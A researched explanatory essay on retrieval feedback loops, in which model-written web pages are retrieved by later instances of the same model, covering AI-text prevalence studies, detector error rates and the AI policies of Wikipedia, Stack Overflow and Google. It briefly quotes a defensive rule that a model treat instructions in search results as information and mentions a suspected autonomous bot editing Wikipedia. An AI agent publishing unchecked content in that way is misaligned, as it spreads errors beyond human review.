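# Retrieval feedback loops when AI agents read web content written by the same model

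## How a model's writing comes back to it through search

A retrieval feedback loop is a cycle in which people publish a language model's text on the web, and a search engine later returns it as a source to another running copy of the same model. The second copy may repeat what the page says, and if someone publishes that answer too, the cycle can start again. This can happen without anyone intending it, because it requires only that people publish what models write and that models look things up, both of which are now common.

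Search is meant to bring in information from outside the model. Developers gave language models search tools partly to keep their answers up to date and partly to reduce invented facts. If a search returns a page the model itself wrote, the model is checking its answer against its own earlier output, and the person reading the answer can't easily tell.

### Instances, weights and context

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over enormous amounts of text. Training is expensive, so a company does it once and copies the resulting file to as many machines as its customers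 need.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. A million people using the same chatbot are talking to a great many instances, all with the same weights. Willison (2024) reproduced a statement by Jason D. Clinton of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, who said that the model is stored in one static file, that tens of thousands of identical servers load it, and that the file never changes after loading. Clinton was replying to users who thought Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, and he saw no way that could have happened.

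Instances of the same model can give different answers because the model chooses each token partly at random. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were, gave it the same six web pages each time, and got ten different answers. Researchers at Anthropic divide a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from run to run. They score the mix from 0 (all bias) to 1 (all variance). Systematic errors, which score near 0, will recur across instances even without the web. A random error stays in one conversation unless something, such as a published web page, carries it to other instances.

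Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives repetition as a reason for caution. Claude operates at such a scale that its errors can compound or recur across conversations, which may make them harder to correct.

Besides its weights, an instance has its context, which is the text available to the model when it produces an answer. The context includes the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's instructions and any documents that a person or tool has supplied. A model can cite a page in its context when it answers from that page, but it cannot attribute an answer that comes from its weights alone to a particular document in its training data.

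### From a question to an answer with sources

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering with the help of documents that a search fetched at the time of the question. The survey *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025) gives it as a formula:

a = G(q, d₁, …, dₖ)

Here q is the query, d₁ to dₖ are the k documents the search returned, G is the language model and a is the answer. The documents therefore limit how good the answer can be, which is why so much research goes into improving the top few results. The formula has no term for who wrote each document.

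The documents come from a search index, the stored copy of pages that a search engine looks through to answer a query. The methods for building and searching an index are much older than language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces many of the ideas in present RAG systems to information retrieval, a field that predates neural networks by decades. It also distinguishes one-shot retrieval from agentic retrieval. In one-shot retrieval, the system searches once and the model answers from the results. In agentic retrieval, an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, can use a search tool and choose when to search and which results to read.

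Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a developer documentation page, describes how Claude searches the web. The model generates a query, Anthropic's servers run the search, and the results go into the context. The model may then search again before writing an answer with citations. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison of several things can take ten or more. In newer versions, the model can first write and run a short program that filters the results so that only the relevant parts reach the context. Each result contains an address, a title, the date of the site's last update and the content, but no field records whether a person or a model wrote the page.

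According to the same documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is recent, changing or outside its training data. It answers without searching when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or coding concepts.

### The loop in five steps

A hypothetical backup program called Tarn has a setting, keep_days, for the number of days it keeps old backups. In some programs, a zero in such a field means "no limit", but in Tarn it means zero days, so the program deletes every old backup the next time it runs. A user who wants to keep backups forever has to enter -1.

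The loop begins when a model writes something. For example, a user asks an instance how to make Tarn keep its backups forever. The question looks technical and settled, so the instance answers from its weights without searching. Tarn is an obscure program and the training data included little about it, so the most likely answer follows the pattern of better-known programs and says to set keep_days to 0. Another instance might have sampled different tokens and answered -1.

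Next, someone publishes the answer. Most chatbot answers are never published, but this user keeps a small technical blog and asks the model to turn its answer into a post. Druck and Smith imitated this step in their experiments by removing the citation marks from a model's answer, then instructing the model to expand the answer into an online article without changing its substance. A post made this way looks like any other how-to page. Without the original conversation, a visitor cannot tell that nobody tried the setting.

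A search engine then has to index the post. Google describes its search as three stages. In crawling, automated programs find and download pages. In indexing, Google analyzes and stores each page and works out whether it is the canonical version, the one that represents a group of near-duplicates. In serving, Google matches users' queries with the stored pages. Google does not guarantee that any page will pass through all three stages, and many blog posts presumably do not. Suppose this one does, and now sits in the index beside Tarn's official manual and a few forum threads.

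Some weeks later, an administrator asks an agent to make sure the company never loses an old backup. The agent, another instance of the model behind the blogger's chatbot, searches for how to keep Tarn backups forever. The post has nearly those words in its title, while the manual covers the topic under "Retention policy", and in this story the search engine ranks the post first. The text of the post then enters the agent's context.

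Finally, the instance repeats the text or acts on it. It may tell the administrator to set keep_days to 0, this time with a link to a source, which the first user didn't get. If it has access to the server, it may change the setting itself, and Tarn will delete the old backups overnight.

This last step need not happen. Under Anthropic's constitution, search results are "conversational inputs", which Claude should evaluate with judgment, and Claude should be skeptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. It should treat any instructions inside a search result as information, not as commands. An agent that also opened the manual might notice the contradiction and enter -1. But skepticism works less well on a clear, tidy post about a backup setting, because the post doesn't look unreliable.

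The second instance has the same weights and could have made the same mistake without the post, so the post's effect depends on how often the model makes that mistake. If the model produces the zero nine times in ten, the post changes little, except that it takes up a place in the search results where a correction might have appeared. The post matters more if the model produces the zero only one time in ten, because it can then make a rare mistake the usual answer for anyone whose agent finds it.

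Whether the loop repeats depends on what the second instance does. If it gives an answer that the administrator pastes into a public forum, the index then holds two pages that recommend the zero. They look like independent sources to the next instance, although both come from one guess. A changed setting on a private server also does damage, but it doesn't continue the loop because search engines can't find it.

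### Three kinds of model-written text

Discussions of this loop often run together three kinds of text, each of which is a subset of the one before.

AI-generated text is text that any language model wrote, wholly or mostly. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) warn of "epistemic recursion", in which AI agents consume AI-generated content, in this broad sense, to produce more of it, and the web drifts away from what humans know at first hand. Their proposal for redesigning the web does not depend on the same model both writing and reading the content.

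Same-model text is text written by the same model that is reading it, whatever the prompt was. If a marketing firm had the blogger's model write a survey of twenty backup programs that included one line on Tarn, the survey would be same-model text for the administrator's agent. A Tarn tutorial written by a competing company's model is AI-generated but is not same-model text.

A self-authored reference is an even narrower category, covering only pages made from the model's own earlier answer to the same question. The blog post qualifies because it expands the model's answer to the question that the agent later looked up. Whether a page qualifies depends on the question, so the same post is only same-model text for an agent looking up which operating systems Tarn supports.

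The difference matters because the evidence comes from opposite ends of this range. Most measurements of how much text is model-written cover AI-generated text in general, since that is what detectors try to recognize. Druck and Smith, for example, collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions and ran them through GPTZero, a commercial detector. It classified 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, counting pages that mix human and AI text. Some of those pages may come from OpenAI's models and some from competitors', and Druck and Smith say that they cannot directly identify the self-authored ones. If the detector is roughly right, the figures are roughly an upper limit on the share of same-model text, but they give no lower limit.

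In the strongest experiment, Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations in which a model's sources included self-authored references, pages the model had written itself. Most runs ended in what they call RAG collapse, where the model gives essentially the same answer every time. They did not test whether other kinds of AI-generated text have the same effect as they accumulate. So even combined with these results, the detector's 42.7% figure doesn't show that two fifths of ChatGPT's sources are pushing it toward collapse. We don't know what share of those pages answer the user's question in the model's own earlier words.

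The boundaries between these categories are also unclear. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then write the article unaided. Druck and Smith point out that such an article is not self-authored by their definition and that no detector would flag it, yet its substance is still the model's answer. Conversely, text from a different model may be more like the model's own than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, an evaluation of more than 350 models, found that on one leaderboard's data two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models with the same provider or a similar architecture had more errors in common, and the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed. A Tarn tutorial written by a competing company's model might well recommend the zero too, as might one written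 by last year's version of the same model, which is strictly a different model.

### Reading a page and training on it

When the administrator's agent reads the blog post, the post enters the context of that task and influences it, but the model's weights don't change. The model keeps nothing between requests, even within a single conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, to continue a conversation containing search results, a developer's program must send those results back with the next request, and the service then restores them to the context. A new conversation won't contain the post unless another search finds it or the product saves notes from one conversation to the next.

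Training changes the model's weights. If a company gathers web pages for its next model and the Tarn post is among them, whatever training takes from the post goes into the new weights, which every instance loads, including instances that never search. A single post among billions of pages may leave no trace. The concern with training is the cumulative effect of many such posts. The best-known form of this is model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy when developers repeatedly train models on model output.

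The two routes also differ in how an error gets corrected. If the blogger learns the truth and changes the 0 to -1, agents that retrieve the post will read the right value once the search engine has fetched the new version. A model trained on the old version keeps whatever it learned until its developer retrains or replaces it.

Reading affects one task at a time, but its effects can still be large because the same post can come up for every instance that searches for the same thing. A thousand administrators could each lose their backups in a separate task without any change to the model's weights, because the error stays in the index and each new instance retrieves it. Druck and Smith's simulations likewise never retrain the model, and its answers converge because the pages it reads change.

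## How much web text language models write

How far the feedback loop reaches depends partly on how much of the web was written by language models. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from a tenth to a half. They differ mostly because research groups counted different pages, and partly because the software that detects AI text makes errors.

### Three samples of the web

The broadest of the three samples comes from Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web roughly once a month. They drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of the 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran the text through Open Pangram, an AI-text detector that the company Pangram released for research. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed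 significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the share was 35%.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) covers only articles. The researchers took 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl, each with at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and the hidden markup that sites use to label articles. They counted an article as AI-generated if most of its text appeared to be, and averaged the results from three detectors. The AI-generated share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. It has barely changed since then, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

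Graphite is a marketing firm that helps companies get traffic from search engines and chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief AI officer, Gregory Druck, and its chief executive, Ethan Smith, ran the RAG collapse simulations. The firm released the detectors' classifications but withheld the web addresses to avoid identifying the companies behind the articles, so outsiders can recompute the shares but can't reread the articles.

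Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that about 35% of new websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from about zero before ChatGPT. They sampled addresses from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, by the month in which the Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025. For each address, they ran the longest paragraph of the oldest copy through Pangram's commercial detector, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

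### New pages and old pages

The 10% figure covers the whole crawl, including pages written long before ChatGPT, while the 35% and 50% figures cover recent pages. If the 35% figure held for all pages published since ChatGPT's release, and no older page contained AI text, an overall share of 10% would mean the newer pages make up 0.10/0.35, or about 29%, of the crawl.

That calculation is shaky because only 10% to 15% of the pages in each crawl sample carry a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center acknowledges that the dated pages are not a random subset. Blogs and news sites usually date what they publish, while product pages and home pages often have no date. So I would not read much into two studies both arriving at 35%, since they sampled different kinds of pages about a year apart.

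Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap with Graphite to the types of page counted. It notes that Pew's 10% figure covers forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less reason to use a chatbot than when they write an article.

The figures for recent pages are probably more relevant to the retrieval loop. Models search mostly for recent information, and a page from 2015 can't describe something that happened last month. Those figures are less relevant to a question about an old program like Tarn, where a search returns a mixture of old forum threads and new tutorials.

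Graphite suggests that the share of AI-written articles leveled off because publishers found that such articles do poorly in search, but this is a guess, since its count doesn't measure publishers' motives. More writers may also now be mixing their own text with a model's and producing articles that are just under half AI-written, which the count would miss. The number of AI-written articles can also change while their share stays constant. The true human share may be somewhat higher than half, because some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) noted when it reported Graphite's earlier count.

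### How detectors work, and how they fail

Some detectors are classifiers that developers train on texts they know were written by humans or by AI. Pangram made Open Pangram this way by retraining Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The resulting model scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew Research Center counted every page that scored 0.2 or more.

Other detectors need no labeled examples. They rely on the fact that language models tend to pick probable words, and they measure how predictable a text is to another language model. The usual measure is perplexity:

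PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the scoring model gives each token based on the ones before it. A low value means the text is predictable, but human writing on a familiar subject is also predictable, and a model given an odd prompt can write unpredictable text. The detector Binoculars therefore compares the text's perplexity with how improbable one model's predictions are under a second model at the same points. It classifies text as AI-generated if its perplexity is unusually low relative to that baseline.

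False positives, human texts that a detector flags as AI, are fairly easy to measure because almost everything published before ChatGPT was written by humans. Graphite ran its three detectors on 15,700 such articles and found false-positive rates between 1.4% and 1.8%. To measure false negatives, AI texts that a detector misses, the firm had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each. GPTZero missed 0.07% of them on average and Copyleaks missed 1.97%. Gemini's articles were the hardest to catch. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts.

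These tests use text that is wholly human or wholly AI, and mixed text is much harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT. GPTZero almost never labeled them "AI", but its false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the test also counted "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts. Graphite's AI count includes the 6.4% of its sample that GPTZero labeled "mixed".

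*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Whether those are errors depends on what one wants to count. Dolezal and Pew's researchers include AI editing on purpose, but a page that a model only copyedited contributes little to the loop, because its facts still come from a person. The 2026 paper also tested AI-written abstracts that had been put through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to escape detection, and the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. The prevalence figures therefore mostly cover publishers who don't try to hide their use of AI.

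### Correcting the count

With known error rates, one can work back from the share of flagged pages to the real share. If p is the real share of AI pages, β the fraction of them that the detector catches and α its false-positive rate, then the flagged share is q = βp + α(1 − p), which gives

p = (q − α)/(β − α)

In the July 2026 sample, q is 0.10, and α is about 0.01, judging by the pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that Open Pangram detected 72% of fully AI-written English text in a standard benchmark, which gives a β of 0.72. With these values, p is about 13%.

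Visokay and colleagues applied this kind of correction in the largest count so far, which covered 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran the Open Pangram detector on every page and Binoculars on the pages containing English. Their statistical model allowed error rates to vary with factors such as language, and they used 30 crawls from before 2022 to estimate false positives. They estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimates were 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

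Two teams used the same archive and the same main detector, a month apart, and got 10% and 32.8% for English pages. Correcting for errors explains only a little of this difference. Another part comes from the choice of pages. Visokay's team excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and only 58% of the archive's page captures meet that minimum. If none of the excluded pages had any AI text, excluding them would raise the 13% to about 22%.

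The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in Visokay's study, but about 1% in Pew's, so the teams evidently used different thresholds or prepared the text differently. The larger estimate also depends on how many AI pages the detectors miss on the real web, which nobody can measure directly because nobody has a labeled sample. I think 10% is too low for pages with a substantial amount of text, but I wouldn't rely much on the narrow margin of error around 24%.

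Both teams found large differences between types of site. The table shows the share that Bestvater and colleagues flagged in two half-year periods, followed by Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate.

| Domain | Flagged, first half of 2021 | Flagged, first half of 2026 | Corrected estimate, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
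| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The flagged share for .gov in 2026 is imprecise because it rests on about five pages out of 669, but the domains rank in a similar order in both studies. Commercial sites have the most to gain from producing text cheaply, and some other sites restrict model-written text.

AI text is also more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimated its share at 11.6% in the most central group, about 900 domains such as WordPress.org and the European Union's site, and at 27.5% in the least central group, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The blog with the wrong Tarn setting would probably be in the least central group. When no well-known site answers a question, pages from such sites may be the only results.

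The same study shows the AI share of all pages rising faster, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. If s is that share, a is the AI share of new pages, and new pages make up a fraction r of the web each year, then s changes by about r(a − s) a year. With a fixed at one half, s keeps rising toward one half, but more and more slowly. Graphite's plateau is therefore consistent with a rising total but doesn't easily explain why growth sped up. Something outside Graphite's sample is probably growing as well, perhaps product and service pages, or old pages that their owners have had a model rewrite.

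### The forecast of 90% by 2026

People who write about AI text often repeat a forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026, and they usually credit it to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes, gives the figure in one sentence, attributes it to unnamed experts, and cites only a 2020 book on deepfakes by Nina Schick. The report says that "as much as 90%" of online content "may be" synthetic, which covers images, audio and video as well as text. The Norwegian fact-checker Faktisk rated the forecast "not verifiable", according to CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks.

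For text on the open web, the forecast was far too high. The largest estimate for all pages in August 2026 is about 24%, and the figure for new English-language articles is about 50%. These studies didn't count images or video and largely missed social media, so they can't show whether the original, broader forecast was right.

### Which model wrote the page

The detectors in these studies don't distinguish same-model text from other AI text. Open Pangram's training data has the same classes for text from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama model. When Dolezal and colleagues tested Pangram's commercial detector on text from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, it performed about equally well on all three. That consistency is useful for counting AI text, but it also means the score is little help in telling which model produced a page. Binoculars was worse at recognizing Claude's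 text than GPT-4o's, but a difference in averages can't identify which model wrote a single page.

One could train a classifier to tell models apart, but it would need fresh samples from every new version and would struggle with pages that a person or a second model had edited. Without one, one would have to estimate the share of same-model text by multiplying the AI share by the model's share of all published AI text, and none of these studies measured the second number. For example, if one model had written a quarter of the AI text on English-only pages, its text would be on about 8% of them.

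Detectors also judge wording, but the loop can carry a model's ideas in text that someone else wrote. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a test in which language models judged whether a human or an AI wrote a document's prose, and whether a human or an AI supplied its ideas. Accuracy correlated strongly with the models' general capability (0.94). Better models may therefore come to recognize when a journalist's article is based on a chatbot's list, but this would not show which AI supplied the list.

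### Diversity, tone and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how the spread of AI text has changed the web. For each belief, they checked whether a measurable feature of each month's sample rose or fell with that month's share of AI text.

The data supported two beliefs. In months with more AI text, pages were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more of them had a positive tone (0.56). Many things changed on the web over those 33 months, so comparing AI pages directly with other pages is more informative. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity was 0.070 between two AI pages and 0.053 between two other pages. The figure for AI pages is a third higher but still very low, as expected for random pages on unrelated subjects. The average positive-tone score was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest.

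They found no significant link between AI text and factual errors, although most American adults in their survey believed there was one. A model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages. That is at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight per month, so this part of the study could easily have missed a moderate change in the error rate.

They also did not find that writing styles had become significantly more alike, but they used a crude measure, the overlap in three-character sequences between pages. Bestvater and colleagues instead counted specific writing habits and found changes. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction nearly tripled, though it remains rare.

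Comparing pages that answer the same question would matter more for the feedback loop. Ten tutorials on Tarn could all recommend the same wrong setting without making the web as a whole noticeably more uniform. An average error rate would not reveal this problem either, because it is the same whether a hundred pages make a hundred different mistakes or all repeat one. An agent that checks several of these pages would find them in agreement only if they repeat the same mistake.

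## What Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Google allow

Who controls web pages partly determines whether the same mistake ends up on several of them. The owner of a personal blog can post whatever a chatbot writes. Wikipedia and the programming site Stack Overflow now ban most model-written text, and their volunteers can refuse or delete contributions. Google decides which pages its users see in search results, and it accepts model-written text unless a site mass-produces pages to attract search traffic.

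These rules affect far more people than the sites' readers. Alex Lum, a longtime Wikipedia administrator in Australia, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that search engines, voice assistants and chatbots all rely on Wikipedia, so they can repeat its false statements when they answer questions. He said that using generative AI to write articles risks "creating a feedback loop of AI making something up". Stack Overflow's owners promote AI systems' reliance on their site, saying in an October 2026 statement reproduced by Slashdot (2026) that its human-validated answers help train models and strengthen retrieval systems.

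### Wikipedia

The volunteers who edit the English Wikipedia moved gradually toward banning AI-generated articles. In 2023 they rejected a ban as too harsh because AI tools could be useful. In August 2025, after article reviewers complained of a flood of bad AI drafts, they adopted a faster deletion procedure, which the German technology site heise describes in *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Deleting an article normally takes a week of discussion, but an administrator can now immediately delete one that a machine obviously wrote and nobody checked. One sign is a chatbot's opening line, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", left in the text.

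The first general guideline followed on November 24, 2025. It described language models as useful tools but said editors should not use them to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline didn't cover existing articles, so an editor could still have a model write a new section for one. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

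Wikipedia's editors replaced their earlier rule on March 20, 2026. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, the new rule prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions. Information Age reports a vote of 40 to 2, while Adair mentions only a discussion among more than 40 editors. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, was worried about AI agents as well as people. Earlier that month, a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can work 24 hours a day and do damage on a scale that no human editor could match. Such an agent also shortens the feedback loop because it can read the web and publish to it with no person in between.

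Editors may still ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, provided the model adds no content of its own. According to the rule, though, the model can change the meaning of a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the result. They must check the original article's sources too, because a translation can carry a mistake from one language edition into another.

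German Wikipedia editors voted for their own ban on model-written text in February 2026, with a majority of almost two thirds. According to heise, the ban has exceptions for machine translation, error detection and research. Because research is allowed, someone can learn a false "fact" from a chatbot and put it into an article in their own words. The ban doesn't cover that sentence, so keeping it out depends on Wikipedia's older requirement for reliable, verifiable sources.

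Enforcement is difficult because good AI-generated text looks like an ordinary encyclopedia article. Under English Wikipedia's rule, editors need more than stylistic signs before they punish anyone, since some people write like language models. Lum pointed out that many volunteers treat em dashes as evidence of AI, although Wikipedia's own style calls for them. Software helps with the more careless cases, but it won't catch someone who cleans up the text first. An automatic filter has looked for edits that may be AI-generated since December 2025, and for citations that may come from a chatbot since September 2026. That same month, Wikipedia's visual editor began to warn people who paste in text that still contains hidden data from a major chatbot.

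The effect of the ban is unknown. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped write about 5% of roughly 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024, but no comparable count seems to exist for articles created since March 2026. By Graphite's count, AI was writing nearly half of new articles on the web a few months after August 2024. The two counts used different methods, but a gap that wide suggests that Wikipedia's sourcing rules and reviewers were keeping out a good deal of model-written text before the ban.

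### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions, banned ChatGPT's answers on December 5, 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. The moderators' reasons still appear in Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026). ChatGPT's answers were often wrong, but they looked plausible and took almost no effort to produce, so people without the expertise to check them posted thousands. An expert often had to read an answer closely to see that it was wrong. Volunteers could not keep up, so the moderators decided to act against users rather than judge each post. They can sanction someone they believe has used AI even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable.

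The moderators on duty that weekend called Stack Overflow's ban temporary because they didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one. By July 2026 it covered everything users post except their own profiles. It also forbids using a model to reword an answer, even just to tidy up the English. Wikipedia's rule is less strict and lets editors use a model in much the same way.

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer sites. The company lets each site choose its own rule on AI text. Where a site permits AI text, users who post it still have to cite it as work that isn't their own. This requirement may help with the feedback loop because it puts a label on the page, where an agent can read it, whereas search results usually contain nothing about who wrote a page.

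The company and its moderators soon disagreed over how to enforce the ban. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop relying on AI detectors, and moderators went on strike from June to August (Liu, 2026, *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*). The ban stayed in place, and in January 2024, after an experiment, Stack Exchange permanently added a banner about the AI policy to Stack Overflow. The company has nonetheless tried AI answers itself, testing an "Answer Assistant" on some of the network's sites to reduce the number of unanswered questions (DevClass, *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*).

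### What the Stack Exchange bans changed

The best evidence about bans comes from the smaller sites in the network, because some banned AI text in the months after ChatGPT's release and others did not. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 sites that had announced bans by April 2023 with the rest. The researchers ran a detector on about 230,000 answers from the first four months after ChatGPT's release and counted those it rated more than 90% likely to be AI-generated, which made up 3.6% of the total. Before the bans, the share was about the same in both groups. Afterward, it fell sharply on the sites with a ban, though not to zero, and rose slightly on the others.

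The real fall in AI-written answers may have been smaller, because moderators on the sites with a ban were also using detectors to find answers to remove. Both the moderators and the researchers would have missed answers that a detector can't recognize, so the count is most accurate for the AI text that moderators could most easily find and delete.

To measure side effects, the same study compared 15 sites with a ban to 85 similar sites without one. After a ban, the number of questions rose by about 13%, and the share that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%. Both effects appeared only on sites about topics outside science and technology. Ma and colleagues suggest that people on those sites value human answers more, and that answerers there had been getting more help from AI.

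Stack Overflow cannot have been one of the matched sites. The highest weekly total in that sample was about 525 questions, while Stack Overflow received 109,120 in November 2022 alone, according to figures collected in Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). *Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex than those on Reddit and received more upvotes. People also posted fewer questions and answers, and there were fewer first-time contributors. The ban came five days after ChatGPT's release, so its effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's. The Reddit comparison separates them only if ChatGPT would have affected both sites in the same way without the ban.

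Without using a detector, Liu studied 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow, from January 2019 to March 2024. Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing such words was about 14% above its earlier trend. As a check, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common, and the list that rose the most was about 7% above trend.

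The model words rose about 29% relative to ordinary words on the third of sites where people had least often edited newly posted answers, but did not rise on the most edited third. Most of those edits were by people revising their own answers, and Liu suggests that people who do this may have had less use for a chatbot. Liu didn't have a record of which sites had banned AI text, so the study can't show whether the bans made any difference. Some of the increase could also come from people who picked up the words by reading what models write.

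Even so, the pattern is a problem for someone with a question about a program like Tarn. The least edited sites were mostly small forums for particular products and technologies, such as the online-shop software Magento, where people write an answer once to solve a specific problem. Such a forum may be one of the few places with any answer about an obscure program.

Stack Overflow now has little new text to protect. Its users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. An agent researching an older programming language can still use a huge archive that people wrote, mostly before ChatGPT. For software released this year, it will usually have to search other sites, often ones with no rule about AI.

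### Google Search

Google once had a spam policy specifically for automatically generated content. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a broader policy against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The policy applies whether people, software or both produced the pages.

Under Google's current policy, a site breaks the rule if, for example, it uses generative AI to make many pages that add nothing for users. Other examples are copying other sites' pages and disguising them by automatically swapping in synonyms, and filling a site with pages that make little sense to a reader but contain popular search terms. In separate guidance for site owners, Google says generative AI is particularly useful for researching a topic and adding structure to original content. The blogger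 who asked a chatbot to write up the Tarn setting did nothing that Google objects to.

Google enforces the policy with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. Sites that break it may rank lower or not appear in results at all. In March 2024, Google manually penalized many sites for excessive AI-generated and low-quality content, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained*. Google also employs people to rate the quality of search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* reports that a reader counted 14 mentions of generative AI in the raters' guidelines, most of them warnings.

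The only figure for the effect of these policies comes from Google. In an April 2024 update to *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search*, the company reported 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in its results, compared with the 40% reduction it had expected. The figure reflects ranking changes as well as the new spam policies, and it includes bad pages that people wrote, so it doesn't show whether the amount of AI text in the results went up or down. Google wasn't trying to reduce that amount.

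In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to the AI-written answers in its search engine (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). These are AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and AI Mode, which answers like a chatbot. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* concludes that a company may not use a model to mass-produce near-identical pages in the hope that Google's AI will repeat them. This prohibits one deliberate way of exploiting the feedback loop, but the policies don't address loops that occur unintentionally, because those involve no manipulation.

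### Which rule would stop the Tarn post

Wikipedia and Stack Overflow restrict text based on its origin, while Google restricts it based on its purpose and quality. The table shows which kinds of text each one's rules would permit.

| Text | Wikipedia | Stack Overflow | Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong answer, pasted in | No | No | Yes |
| The same wrong answer in a person's own words | Only with a reliable source | Probably | Yes |
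| A chatbot's correct answer, pasted in | No | No | Yes |
| A person's correct answer with a model's light copyediting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thousands of pages that a model generated to attract searches | No | No | No |

Google's policy would not stop the post that recommends setting keep_days to 0. The post is a single page, the blogger wrote it to help people, and it reads well. A reviewer would have to install Tarn or study its manual to find anything wrong with it. The policy would not stop ten such posts on ten different blogs either, because each one looks useful on its own.

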